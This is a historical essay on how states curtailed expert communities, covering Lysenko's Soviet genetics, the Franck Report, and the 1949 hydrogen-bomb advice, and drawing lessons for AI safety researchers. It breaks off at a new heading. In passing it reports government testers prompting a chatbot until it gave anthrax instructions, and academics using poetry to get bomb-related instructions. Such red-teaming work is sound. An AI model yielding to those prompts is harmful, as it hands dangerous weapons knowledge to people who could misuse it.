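# How governments have curtailed independent expert communities, and what that means for AI safety researchers

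## What expert autonomy is and how a government can limit it

Expert autonomy is the ability of a technical community to choose its questions, publish its findings, advise candidly and warn the public without the state's permission. Few communities have ever had it in full, because governments pay for much of the research, hold some of the information that researchers need, and decide who may enter a country or a laboratory. Researchers depend most on the state in fields that bear on war and public safety, where outsiders also most need their frank opinion. The people best able to judge a technical danger can often do so only as long as officials allow them access. For example, a physicist who thinks a weapons programme is a mistake has probably learned most of what matters about it from papers that the government can take away.

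Governments have curtailed the autonomy of Soviet geneticists, American nuclear physicists and cryptographers, among others. This history is now also relevant to AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Their conclusions can be unwelcome to both companies and governments.

### Four freedoms

Expert autonomy has at least four parts: the freedom to research, to publish, to advise officials and to warn the public. A government can take away one and leave the rest. Freedom to research means being able to pick a problem and work on it. Publishing lets other specialists check the result. Advising happens mostly in private and depends on somebody in office wanting to listen. Warning the public means speaking to voters who cannot check the work themselves.

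Early in the history of nuclear fission, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to limit the freedom to publish without limiting the freedom to do research. In spring 1939 he asked colleagues to stop publishing on fission while they went on studying it, but some refused. He then proposed that journals record when each paper arrived, to settle who had been first, and hold it back until release seemed safe, but nobody could enforce that either. *We've Been Here Before*, by the historians Aidinoff and Kaiser, recounts an unintended effect of withholding papers. The Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov noticed the sudden shortage of fission papers in the *Physical Review* and pressed Soviet officials harder to take fission seriously. Once the US Army took over the American work in 1942, as the Manhattan Project, research and publication were no longer controlled separately, because the same officers controlled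 the information, the materials and the staff.

After the Second World War, some senior physicists advised the government in private. Others, many of them younger, formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists to lobby for civilian control and disarmament, and the FBI and the House Committee on Un-American Activities targeted them with selective leaks and public hearings. Gaining one freedom can also mean giving up another. An adviser who accepts access to secrets gains officials' attention but gives up much of the right to tell anyone else what the secrets imply.

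### How experts come to influence a government

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) offered a theory of why governments listen to specialists in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. He defined an epistemic community as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" whose knowledge gives them an accepted claim to speak on policy in that domain. Its members share four things: values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about cause and effect in their field, tests for what counts as good evidence, and a policy project that they expect to improve human welfare. Haas wrote that members would withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined their beliefs about cause and effect, whereas an interest group would not, and this does much to distinguish the two. Many real experts would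 probably not meet that standard.

In this account, experts gain influence when officials are uncertain what to do. Officials often look beyond their habits for help only after a crisis, though experts can sometimes prompt them to do so with an alarming report. The experts then explain what causes what, trace how one problem will affect another, and may change what officials take the national interest to be. Their influence lasts if they hold posts in advisory and regulatory bodies. Haas acknowledged that officials may also want advice to justify a choice they have already made, and can spread the blame to the experts if the policy fails.

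*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) collected further conditions from later research. Experts persuade more easily when they can reach every top decision-maker, when they join the debate before its terms are set, when they have respected quantitative data, and when rival networks are less united. Cross hypothesizes that a group's internal cohesion matters more than earlier writers thought. Haas had noted that when specialists split into factions, politics tended to settle the matter more than technical merit did.

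The same conditions also show how a government can strip experts of their influence. It can close the committee that gave them access, promote a rival group, or declare the question settled. Haas gave this possibility two sentences. He cited Nazi medicine and the biology of the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko as pathological cases and wrote that social pressure stopped them. That is too optimistic, since military defeat ended Nazi medicine and Lysenko's influence over Soviet biology lasted about three decades.

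### The means a state has

Arrest is the most visible way to silence an expert, but it is one of the rarer ways in most countries. Many of the other methods are administrative.

- Officials who revoke a security clearance, which is a government's permission to see classified information, cost an adviser the job and the evidence together.
- Classification makes it an offence to disclose certain information, and under the American doctrine of "born secret" knowledge of nuclear weapon design counts as classified from the moment anyone thinks of it.
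- Prepublication review, whether a legal duty or a voluntary promise, puts a manuscript on an agency's desk before the author may publish it.
- Funding agencies can cancel a grant or stop inviting proposals on a subject, and researchers then move to questions that someone will pay for.
- Abolishing an advisory body leaves its members free to talk but takes away the meeting at which officials had to hear them.
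- Refusing a passport or a visa keeps researchers from foreign colleagues, and a foreigner whose residence depends on the visa has a strong reason to stay quiet.
- An investigation costs time and legal fees and can expose private correspondence, even when it ends without a charge.
- Dismissal takes away the salary and the laboratory, and arrest takes away everything else.
- By adopting an official doctrine, a government makes one answer to a scientific question a matter of loyalty, so that contrary evidence counts as dissent.

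Most of these measures affect many more people than their direct targets. Researchers who watch a colleague lose a clearance or a grant may drop a subject without anyone asking them to. Lawyers call this self-censorship a chilling effect.

### When limits are legitimate

Some technical knowledge is dangerous in itself. Aidinoff and Kaiser note that few scientists or officials after 1945 thought everything about nuclear weapons should be public, and they call some of the safeguards clearly appropriate. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives an example from AI. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced instructions for making anthrax at home. The newspaper agreed not to name the system, and hardly anyone would call that censorship.

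Elected officials also have a claim to authority that experts lack. Haas observed that even a technical decision determines who gets what and who loses out. Knowing how a reactor fails does not qualify an engineer to decide how much risk a town should bear. Some of the critics in Haas's survey feared that leaving such decisions to specialists would shut the public out.

Experts can also be wrong or self-interested. Haas held that epistemic communities produce agreement, but that what they agree on need not be true. Cross reviews critics including David Toke, who argues that governments may know more than specialists about getting through a crisis, and Ronald Krebs, who asks whether specialists are serving their own careers or their countries' interests. The money in AI makes suspicion of self-interest hard to dismiss. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the British institute, sold a stake in the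 AI company Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. The New York Times put the company's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and reported in May 2026 that it might soon reach $900 billion. Aidinoff and Kaiser criticize nuclear secrecy harshly, but they also insist that self-policing by experts is never enough.

But a good reason for one limit doesn't justify every limit. American nuclear classification began by protecting real secrets, but according to Aidinoff and Kaiser, it grew until it cut off legitimate research and stifled political debate. Officials often cited national security to deny information to the lawyers of accused critics. The system also failed to stop the Soviet Union from building fission and then fusion weapons within a few years, with some help from wartime spies.

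People who look to this history for guidance on AI still disagree about the value of secrecy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on it. One concludes that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success, another stresses that Soviet spying undermined the Manhattan Project's security, and a third argues that secrecy damages deliberation and trust.

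A rough test is whether a limit would have applied equally to an expert who agreed with the government. A rule against publishing weapon designs passes this test, but withdrawing an adviser's clearance for opposing a weapon fails it.

### AI safety researchers and where they work

The AI safety field is small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, posted on the forum LessWrong, estimated that it had about 600 full-time technical workers and another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The post calls its estimate an intuitive guess, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output. Readers objected that the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind looked low, and one estimated from past revisions that the count might need to rise by 50 to 100 percent. Even with that increase, the field would have had some two thousand people in 2025, few enough for a handful of government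 decisions to affect a large share of them.

Many AI safety researchers work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They can study a model before the public sees it, but their employer has a large say in what they publish. Their skills are scarce, which gives them some leverage over that employer. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) applied Haas's idea to AI researchers in general and pointed out that nearly all of them are employees, whose successes as activists had depended on a coherent culture and high demand for their skills. In April 2018, some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It is much less clear whether the leverage these employees had over their employer would work on a government.

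Third-party evaluators test the labs' models. The best known, METR, is a nonprofit that accepts no money from AI companies and turns down donations made by or at the direction of frontier lab employees. It still relies on the companies for access to their models and for free tokens, the units in which labs meter model use. It also gets some of its income from governments, including funding from the British institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the US Federal Trade Commission's investigation of the leading labs also covers METR.

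Researchers at universities and other nonprofits usually have less access but more freedom to publish. They can still do a lot with public models alone. For example, The New York Times mentions Italian academics who used poetry to get bomb-related instructions from a model. These researchers are vulnerable because they depend on outside money. Haas cites work on how funding agencies' leanings and career prospects steer specialists towards some questions and away from others.

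Finally, some researchers work for the state. Britain's AI Security Institute, or AISI, has over 100 technical staff and priority access to top models, and its stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The New York Times reported £360 million of government backing, compared with about $10 million in 2026 for its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the British institute has no regulatory power, and the labs do not tell its researchers how they train their models. Its staff have an audience in government that university researchers lack, but they share much of their work only with certain agencies and companies. They also publish some findings. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in April 2026, the institute tested the model and published its findings six days after the announcement.

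Belfield judged in 2020 that the AI community met most of the conditions for persuading governments, but expected the opportunity to shrink as AI became less novel and more political. AI has since become far more political. The pressures researchers face also depend on where they work. Visa rules may matter most at a university, and security clearances at a government institute.

### Famous cases and missing ones

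The best-known past cases are a poor sample for judging what such pressures do. Aidinoff and Kaiser complain that commentators keep returning to the Manhattan Project, or to the 1975 meeting at Asilomar where molecular biologists drew up rules for research on recombinant DNA. They describe J. Robert Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing as a late example of a long-routine practice that had fallen hardest on younger physicists. Anyone who knew only his case would think the danger was to eminent people with powerful enemies.

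The well-known cases are also a biased sample. A case tends to become famous because there was a public fight, with defenders and a transcript, and often because the expert turned out to be right. Scientists who dropped a topic after a funding officer privately discouraged it, or softened a report to stay on a committee, left almost nothing for a historian to find, and they may well outnumber the scientists in the famous cases. Governments that overruled mistaken experts also get little attention.

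Haas's remedy was to compare places where an expert community was active with places where it was not, and to look at the years before and after. Two decades later, Cross found that most researchers had stuck to single cases. A few well-recorded episodes can show how each means works in practice, though not how often governments silence experts. Episodes that match AI poorly may still be useful. Hatz argues that we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

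The same questions apply to every episode, whatever the science: what the experts wanted to say, what the state did and how, who defended the experts, which freedoms they kept, and how losing the others harmed them and their country.

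## Soviet genetics, 1935 to 1965

In the early 1930s Soviet geneticists did work that researchers in American and German laboratories admired and copied. By the end of 1948 the Soviet government had banned genetics and replaced it with the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose methods mostly did not work. This is usually the first example people give of a state wrecking a science. It is an imperfect match for AI safety, because the geneticists were contradicting a farming programme the government had already adopted, not warning about a dangerous new technology.

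### Two theories of heredity

Mendelian genetics holds that parents pass on discrete units called genes, carried on chromosomes. Genes sometimes mutate, but not in response to what the organism needs, and a wheat plant that has lived through a cold spring does not pass on any hardiness it gained to its seed. A breeder who wants hardier wheat has to cross varieties, grow the offspring and keep the ones with the right genes. This is slow, and Soviet geneticists were promising new varieties in four or five years.

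Lysenko said he could do it in two or three. He eventually denied that genes existed and taught that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life, so that a farmer could "retrain" a plant by changing its surroundings. He had started from a real effect. Winter wheat needs a spell of cold before it will flower, so farmers normally sow it in autumn, but if they chill the damp seed first, they can sow it in spring and it can still ripen that summer. Lysenko called this treatment vernalization. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) notes that researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany had already studied it without seeing higher yields. Lysenko added the claims that vernalization would greatly raise harvests and that the change would become hereditary.

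Geneticists already knew that the second claim was false. The first claim needed field trials, and in November 1929 four leading plant scientists wrote in the farming press that the technique was promising but should be thoroughly tested before farms adopted it. The government ordered farms to use it in 1931 anyway. By 1935 it was clear that treating the seed took an unrealistic amount of labour and could reduce germination. Lysenko blamed enemies and rejected statistics. Many of the gains he reported were imaginary, since standard trials did not reproduce them.

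Lysenko's later promises were wilder. In late 1946 Stalin gave him 200 grams of seed from branching wheat, which has several ears on one stalk, and Lysenko promised to get 15,000 kilograms per hectare from it. Ordinary Soviet wheat then yielded 700 to 800, and about 2,000 in exceptionally good conditions. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, he knew that earlier attempts to farm branching wheat had failed. Lysenko also denied that members of one species compete with each other, so he recommended planting trees in clusters, where the seedlings would supposedly cooperate. Memorial University's teaching page on Lysenko says he believed one species could turn into another, and suggests that contaminated seed would give that impression.

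Some biologists outside the Soviet Union, especially in France and Germany, still believed that acquired traits could be inherited, so the idea was not in itself a crank one. A few Russian writers now present Lysenko as a pioneer of epigenetics, the study of changes in gene activity that leave the DNA sequence alone, some of which can pass to offspring. But even a generous reading of epigenetics would not justify his yield figures, which were the reason the government backed him.

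### Lysenko's rise and Vavilov's fall

Lysenko's main victim was Nikolai Vavilov, a plant geneticist who had collected seeds in some 50 countries because he thought the world's crop diversity could end hunger. In 1929 the government made Vavilov the first president of the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences. He also ran the Institute of Plant Industry and the Institute of Genetics. In February 1930 he wrote to Theodosius Dobzhansky, a geneticist working in America, that research conditions were continuously improving.

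Then Stalin forced the peasants onto collective farms. Collectivization, grain seizures and drought caused the famine of 1932 and 1933, which killed about six million people. Officials wanted a remedy within a season or two, and the commissar for agriculture told Vavilov to give Lysenko full assistance, which he did in good faith. Lysenko's background also helped him, because he was a peasant's son and the state was replacing the old educated class. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko* adds that political leaders preferred his plain speech to the restrained language of academics. Isai Prezent, who headed a society of Marxist biologists, joined him in 1932 and helped turn his farm techniques into a doctrine. In 1935 they named it after Ivan Michurin, a popular fruit breeder who had just died and whose main ideas had nothing in common with theirs.

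Vavilov lost the presidency of the academy that year. In April 1937 Lysenko complained that its leaders were giving him poor support, and soon afterwards the state shot the new president and two deputies. It shot 12 of the academy's 52 full members between 1936 and 1938. The state was killing people in every field during the Great Purge, so it would be wrong to attribute all 12 deaths to the dispute over heredity. Lysenko became president in 1938.

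His part in Vavilov's death is much clearer. In June 1939 Prezent and Lysenko wrote to Vyacheslav Molotov, the prime minister, that Vavilov's public remarks were anti-Soviet and that he and other geneticists were trying "to give the impression of science being persecuted in our country". Borinskaya and colleagues hold that this letter prompted Vavilov's arrest in 1940. He died of starvation in prison in January 1943. Lysenko took over the Institute of Genetics, and a former student of Vavilov's took over the Institute of Plant Industry and dismissed nearly all of Vavilov's followers. An incomplete list for that institute alone includes at least 10 leading researchers who were shot or died in prison, 12 more who spent years in prison or exile, and over 26 who lost their jobs.

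Genetics survived all this, and schools and universities went on teaching it. Biologists went on criticizing Lysenko in print and at meetings, and after the war many wrote to the party's Central Committee. In December 1945, leaders of the Academy of Sciences, the country's senior scientific body, protested against his election to its governing presidium. Biologists from several disciplines attacked his views at Moscow State University in November 1947 and February 1948. In April 1948 even Yuri Zhdanov, a chemist whose father was one of Stalin's closest associates, criticized Lysenko before a gathering of party officials.

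Foreign colleagues helped too. Dobzhansky translated one of Lysenko's books in 1946 so that biologists abroad could judge it, and they judged it harshly. But as the Cold War set in, Stalin began to suspect anyone who sided with his former allies, and foreign support may have done the geneticists as much harm as good.

### The session of August 1948

In October 1947 Lysenko bypassed his critics and wrote to Stalin about branching wheat. He asked for administrative measures against geneticists, whose science he said served eugenics and racism. Stalin replied four days later that Michurin's theory was the only scientific one in biology, and promised the party's support.

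Stalin and Lysenko prepared the final attack on genetics together. According to Medvedev (2003), in *Stalin och Lysenko*, Stalin returned to his Kremlin office late on 27 July 1948, after ten days' absence through illness. His first visitors were Lysenko and the senior party leader Georgy Malenkov, who wanted his approval for the speech Lysenko was about to give. Stalin had had the draft since 23 July, and he edited it closely. The historian Kirill Rossianov, who studied the marked-up text in *Editing Nature* (1993), found that Stalin had cut a section on "bourgeois" biology and replaced that word elsewhere with terms such as "reactionary". Next to a sentence claiming that every science has a class character, Stalin wrote a mocking note asking whether that included mathematics. So he wanted Lysenko's biology to be true for everyone, not only for workers.

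The agricultural academy met in Moscow from 31 July to 7 August, with about 700 people present. Lysenko's speech filled the first day. The English text, *Soviet Biology* (Lysenko, 1950), begins by crediting Darwin with founding scientific biology and then turns to errors that the classic Marxist authors had found in him. Of the 56 speakers who followed, 8 defended genetics, and they asked for little. The botanist Petr Zhukovskii invited Lysenko to write a textbook and promised to accept his method if it worked in practice, and the physiologist Boris Zavadovskii pointed out that millions of hectares were growing wheat and rye that geneticists had bred. Most of the others, including 15 of the 35 full members whom the authorities had just appointed, denounced the geneticists. Beletsky (1948), a philosopher at Moscow State University, described how his colleagues there had resisted Lysenko.

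Some of those present still believed that the party would not rule on a scientific question. Lysenko's closing remarks ended that belief. Asked in a note what the Central Committee thought of his report, Lysenko (1948), in *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science*, answered that it "has examined my report and approved it". The transcript records an ovation, with everyone standing. Three of the eight defenders recanted at once and four later. Only the geneticist Joseph Rapoport refused. The party expelled him, and it took him ten years to get back into science.

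### Dismissals, arrests and textbooks

On 23 August the minister of higher education ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively fought Lysenko's doctrine. Prezent took charge of the biology faculty at Moscow State University, where the departments of genetics and Darwinism lost their entire staffs. Officials closed laboratories and had biology textbooks withdrawn and destroyed, along with the mutant strains that geneticists had spent years breeding. No new Soviet genetics textbook appeared until 1963. One surviving statement of the new line, *Party Control of Science* (Seventeen Moments in Soviet History), credits Lenin and Stalin with discovering Michurin for the nation.

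Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed an Academy of Sciences commission on the history of Soviet genetics, counted 127 teachers dismissed in autumn 1948 alone, 66 of them professors. He estimated that several thousand people were dismissed, demoted or removed from leading posts after the 1948 session. A figure of more than 3,000 biologists "dismissed or imprisoned" also circulates widely, but it can mislead because it counts people who lost a leading post together with people who went to prison. Nobody knows how many geneticists and agronomists the state shot in the 1930s. The killings that historians can document mostly took place between 1936 and 1943. Most victims of the 1948 session lost their work, though Borinskaya and colleagues also report three suicides among biologists after it.

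The losses were smaller in the Academy of Sciences than in the universities. The Academy's president, the physicist Sergei Vavilov, was Nikolai's brother. He declared publicly that Lysenko was right and promised to eliminate "reactionary" biology, and in return the authorities let the Academy do its own purging. He wrote in his diary that it was all "so sad and shameful". It is hard to say whether he should have refused. More people would probably have lost their posts if he had, but every Soviet biologist could see from his statement that the country's leading scientist had given in.

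Some breeders saved their work, and kept some freedom to do research, by concealing their methods. Pavel Luk'ianenko, another student of Vavilov's, had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding, rust-resistant wheat, but he told the session that it came from Michurinist biology. Spinuzzi (2017), in *Reading :: Stalinist Science*, describes the same behaviour in other sciences, where researchers kept Lysenko's doctrine out of their disciplines while appearing to comply.

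### Why physics escaped

Soviet physicists faced the same kind of attack. For almost thirty years, party philosophers and some physicists accused relativity and quantum mechanics of "idealism", meaning that the theories were too abstract and made matter less real than Marxism required. In the late 1940s the critics added the charge of "cosmopolitanism", or disloyal sympathy with the West. Officials then planned a national conference of physicists for March 1949, and many feared that it would do to physics what the 1948 session had done to biology. Pollock (2009), in *From Partiinost' to Nauchnost' and Not Quite Back Again*, cites the transcript of the conference's organizing committee, but the conference itself never took place.

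The usual explanation for the cancellation is the atomic bomb. The American Spectator's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1995), a review of David Holloway's book, reports that Stalin called off the conference and told Lavrenty Beria, who ran the bomb project, "Leave them in peace." In another version, Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, warned Stalin that even a philosophical discussion would wreck the production schedule, because the whole programme rested on the two suspect theories. These are reported conversations and deserve some caution, but the motive is plausible because the first Soviet bomb test was only months away. *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (Vizgin, 1999) gathers much other material to show that physicists deliberately used the bomb as protection through the 1940s and 1950s.

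The bomb project cannot fully explain why physics survived, because physics also survived the 1930s, before the project existed. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing Holloway in The New York Review of Books, thought that physics had leaders of great courage, such as Igor Tamm, and no ambitious charlatan like Lysenko. The absence of a Lysenko is the more convincing explanation, since the geneticists Vavilov and Rapoport were also courageous. Kojevnikov (1998), in *Rituals of Stalinist Culture at Work*, sees the physics dispute of the late 1940s as driven by a fight between physicists at Moscow State University and those at the Academy of Sciences, which either side could have won.

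The bomb is still the best explanation for 1949, though. Stalin needed wheat at least as badly as plutonium, but failure was easier to excuse in agriculture than in physics. Lysenko could blame a poor harvest on weather or saboteurs and promise a better one next year. Nobody could explain away a failed bomb test, and the physicists' critics could not have built a bomb that worked.

The physicists later used their standing to help the biologists. In 1956 and 1957 genetics laboratories opened inside the Academy of Sciences' physics institutes, beyond Lysenko's control, and the Academy founded an Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk, in Siberia. *Against Lysenkoites' Hegemony* describes how physicists and biologists with ties to nuclear and other defence projects argued for genetics before the Academy's presidium, mainly by pointing to the rapid growth of molecular biology. Tamm,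 a theoretical physicist, could lecture on the subject more safely than a geneticist could. In a letter held by the National Library of Medicine, he told Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, that he was proud to have been the first in his country to lecture on Crick's theory, in 1956.

### The Letter of Three Hundred

After Stalin died in March 1953, Lysenko won the support of the new leader, Nikita Khrushchev, with further promises of large harvests. Biologists wrote to the leadership individually and got no answer. Three of them, Vladimir Aleksandrov, D. V. Lebedev and Yuri Olenov, then drafted a joint 21-page memorandum on the state of Soviet biology and collected signatures. It went to the Central Committee's presidium on 11 October 1955. The memorandum and the statements that followed it became known as the Letter of Three Hundred.

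The letter's signatories mattered as much as its argument. Besides biologists, they included the physicist Andrei Sakharov, the future Nobel laureates in physics Tamm and Lev Landau, and senior figures from the nuclear and space programmes such as Yuli Khariton, Yakov Zel'dovich and Mstislav Keldysh. Khrushchev reportedly called the letter outrageous, but he could not easily punish the people who built his weapons. The signatories also wrote to the party in private, and the text did not appear in a Soviet newspaper until *Pravda* printed it in 1989. Others protested in the same way. The Ershov Archive's *Letter to the presidium of the Communist party central Committee* (1956), written in April of that year, is a protest against Lysenko's contempt for physical and mathematical methods in biology.

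Lysenko resigned as president of the agricultural academy in 1956, but he remained Khrushchev's adviser on farming. Criticizing Lysenko was still risky, and he held the presidency again for a time in 1961 and 1962. The Academy of Sciences kept resisting, and Pollock cites a record of Khrushchev threatening in July 1964 to break it up. The Central Committee removed Khrushchev in October 1964 for reasons that went well beyond biology, and this left Lysenko without a patron. He lost control of the Institute of Genetics in 1965.

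Lysenko's followers stayed on in many agricultural colleges. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the 1948 session, ran the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978. The state also kept punishing people who wrote about the affair. *Human genetics in troubled times and places* reports that the biologist Zhores Medvedev secretly circulated a history of it, and that after the history appeared in English, the authorities confined him in a psychiatric hospital and later kept him from returning from a research visit to London.

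### Ideology or rivalry

Many accounts hold that the party imposed its ideology on science, and that Marxism favoured Lysenko because it taught that a changed environment can remake living things, including people. Borinskaya and colleagues partly agree, listing Stalin's wish to subordinate science to ideology among the causes, along with the Cold War, the hope of miracle harvests and quarrels between schools of biologists. The two historians who did most to examine the ideology were more sceptical. David Joravsky, in *The Lysenko Affair* (1970), found no real link between the inheritance of acquired traits and Soviet communists' beliefs about people and society, and emphasised political bosses' desire for quick results from farms. Loren Graham, in *Science and Philosophy in the Soviet Union* (1972), argued that nothing in Marxist philosophy of nature required Lysenko's biology. Both thought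 ideology mattered as a weapon in the dispute, but neither thought Marxist doctrine itself had decided who won.

Evidence from other communist countries supports them. East Germany had the same official philosophy and much the same pressure from Moscow, yet Lysenko's biology found almost no support there. In Hungary, open criticism of it began as early as 1953.

Later historians paid more attention to what the scientists themselves did. Nikolai Krementsov, in *Stalinist Science* (1997), described scientists and party officials who depended on each other, with rival groups of scientists learning to present their own aims in the party's language. Kojevnikov goes further, pointing out that biology was only one of five great ideological successes the party claimed in scholarship between 1947 and 1951, and that the other four do not fit the picture of a purge. In linguistics, for example, Nikolai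 Marr's anti-Western doctrine was the equivalent of Lysenko's, but in 1950 it lost to conventional, internationally accepted scholarship. Kojevnikov thinks the party had passed on to scholars its own rituals of criticism and self-criticism, in which the outcome could depend on how the participants acted. Beletsky, who spoke for Lysenko in 1948, had sent Stalin a letter in 1946 attacking a rival philosopher's textbook, and that letter may have set off the first of the five disputes.

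According to Pollock, Lysenko came under harsh criticism inside the Central Committee during Stalin's last years, as the official ideological standard shifted from party loyalty towards scientific truth, and Khrushchev later prolonged his power. Lysenko's ally Prezent lost his posts in 1951, but Pollock attributes this to the campaign against "cosmopolitans" rather than to that shift, since Prezent and many of the people he had promoted were Jewish.

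Rivalry explains much about who denounced whom, but not why seven of the eight defenders of genetics recanted. Scientists had quarrelled over Lysenko for more than a decade, and he had not defeated his opponents until Stalin decided the dispute in his favour. An ambitious scientist can give a government the accusation and the vocabulary, but only the government can make disagreement a firing offence.

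### What the ban cost

Soviet biologists missed the years when foreign colleagues worked out the structure of DNA and founded molecular biology. Lysenko's followers controlled the teaching, so the damage outlasted him by a generation or more. Particular ideas were wasted too. *Lysenko and the Screwworm Fly* reports that the Soviet geneticist Alexander Serebrovsky worked out how to control pests by releasing insects with rearranged chromosomes, decades before others put the principle of using a pest against its own kind into practice. His proposal got nowhere in the turmoil of the 1930s. The party drove Rapoport out while he was working on chemicals that cause mutations, a way to speed up breeding.

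The harm to farming is harder to measure. Farms wasted labour on chilling seed and land on bad planting schemes, and the country lost breeders whose varieties would have helped. But breeders like Luk'ianenko went on producing good wheat under a false label. Lysenko's reports are useless for estimating the net effect.

The dates don't support the claim, sometimes made in popular accounts, that Lysenko caused the Soviet famines. The famine of 1932 and 1933 followed collectivization and the grain seizures, before he had much power over Soviet biology. The postwar famine killed about two million people in 1946 and 1947, before the ban on genetics. If anything, the famines helped Lysenko rise, because after each one the government wanted a quick cure and someone to blame, and he offered both.

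## The Oppenheimer security hearing, 1954

American physicists came out of the Second World War with a standing that Soviet geneticists never had. They had built the atomic bomb, and officials of both parties wanted their advice. The best known, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory at Los Alamos and then chaired the main scientific advisory committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear work. On 29 June 1954 the commission barred him from nuclear secrets. He kept his job at a research institute in Princeton and his freedom to publish, but he could no longer advise the government on nuclear weapons. His enemies had gone after him partly because of his past advice.

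### The campaigns of 1945 and 1946

Scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago had largely finished their share of the work by spring 1945, and some began to worry about what the Army would do with the bomb. In June a committee of seven under the physicist James Franck wrote a report for the secretary of war. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because Soviet scientists already understood the basic facts and could retrace the American steps. It also argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement, and that without an agreement there would be an arms race. The committee proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It did not rule out bombing Japan afterwards, if the United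 Nations and the American public approved. The committee guessed that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

Army censors inked out one full sentence and altered others. The committee had asked that the decision not be left to "military tacticians alone", and the censor replaced this with vaguer words about tactics. Within days, the Science Panel (1945) acknowledged an obligation to use the weapons "to help save American lives". The panel was four physicists whom the government had asked about the first use of the bomb, and they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Oppenheimer was one of the four, so he sided with the officials in this argument.

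Leo Szilard then tried to reach the president directly. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published the surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Sixty-nine colleagues signed with Szilard. According to *Szilard Petition*, a page from the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History, neither Truman nor the secretary of war saw it before Hiroshima. Two later lists in the same Army file sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", often with the date their employment ended. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, concludes that officials drew up the lists to retaliate. That is a reasonable guess, but the lists alone do not prove that anyone lost a job over the petition.

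The campaign for civilian control went much better. In October 1945 the War Department backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have let serving officers help run atomic energy and set heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Oppenheimer supported it at first. Many younger scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos did not. They formed associations and went to Washington to explain fission to senators and reporters. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill, and in August 1946 Truman signed an amended version that put five civilian commissioners in charge. The scientists had several advantages that the Chicago petitioners had lacked: they could speak in public, few members of Congress understood the subject, and nobody had yet settled the terms of the debate. Haas and Cross would expect officials to listen to experts in roughly those conditions.

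But the scientists did not get everything they wanted. The new Atomic Energy Act kept tight controls on nuclear information, which gave rise to the "born secret" doctrine. It also required the commissioners to judge the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people in the programme, a clause the commission applied to Oppenheimer eight years later.

### The advice of October 1949

After the Soviet test of August 1949, Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, and the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. It would use a fission bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until the nuclei fused. The commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October, while the ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe.

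Some of their grounds were technical. The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that the only way to find out whether a design worked was to build and test it, and that the hydrogen bomb would almost certainly need tritium, which had to come from reactors. It might do no more damage per dollar than the fission bombs the country already had. The members still thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. They were alarmed that the explosion had no upper limit, since engineers could always add more deuterium, which was cheap. One bomb might devastate hundreds of square miles, and nobody could use it on a military target without killing a great many civilians.

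All eight opposed an all-out effort, but they disagreed on how absolute the refusal should be. Oppenheimer and five others wrote that the Super "might become a weapon of genocide" and should never be produced. They thought the American stock of fission bombs would be enough to answer a Soviet Super. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they would have made an American promise not to develop it depend on a matching Soviet promise. They expected existing instruments to detect a test if another country cheated.

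In the same report, they asked for more study of how to expand production of bomb material and for more work on battlefield nuclear weapons, so they were not pacifists. They also wanted the commission to declassify enough about the Super for the government to explain its decision to the public.

Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead on 31 January 1950. People still argue about whether the committee was right. Its majority doubted that the Soviet Union would have such a weapon within a decade, but Soviet physicists tested a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955. On the other hand, the design Teller was promoting in 1949 did not work. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found one that did in 1951, and Oppenheimer then supported building it. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York, first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, judged the 1949 advice basically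 correct.

### How the case began

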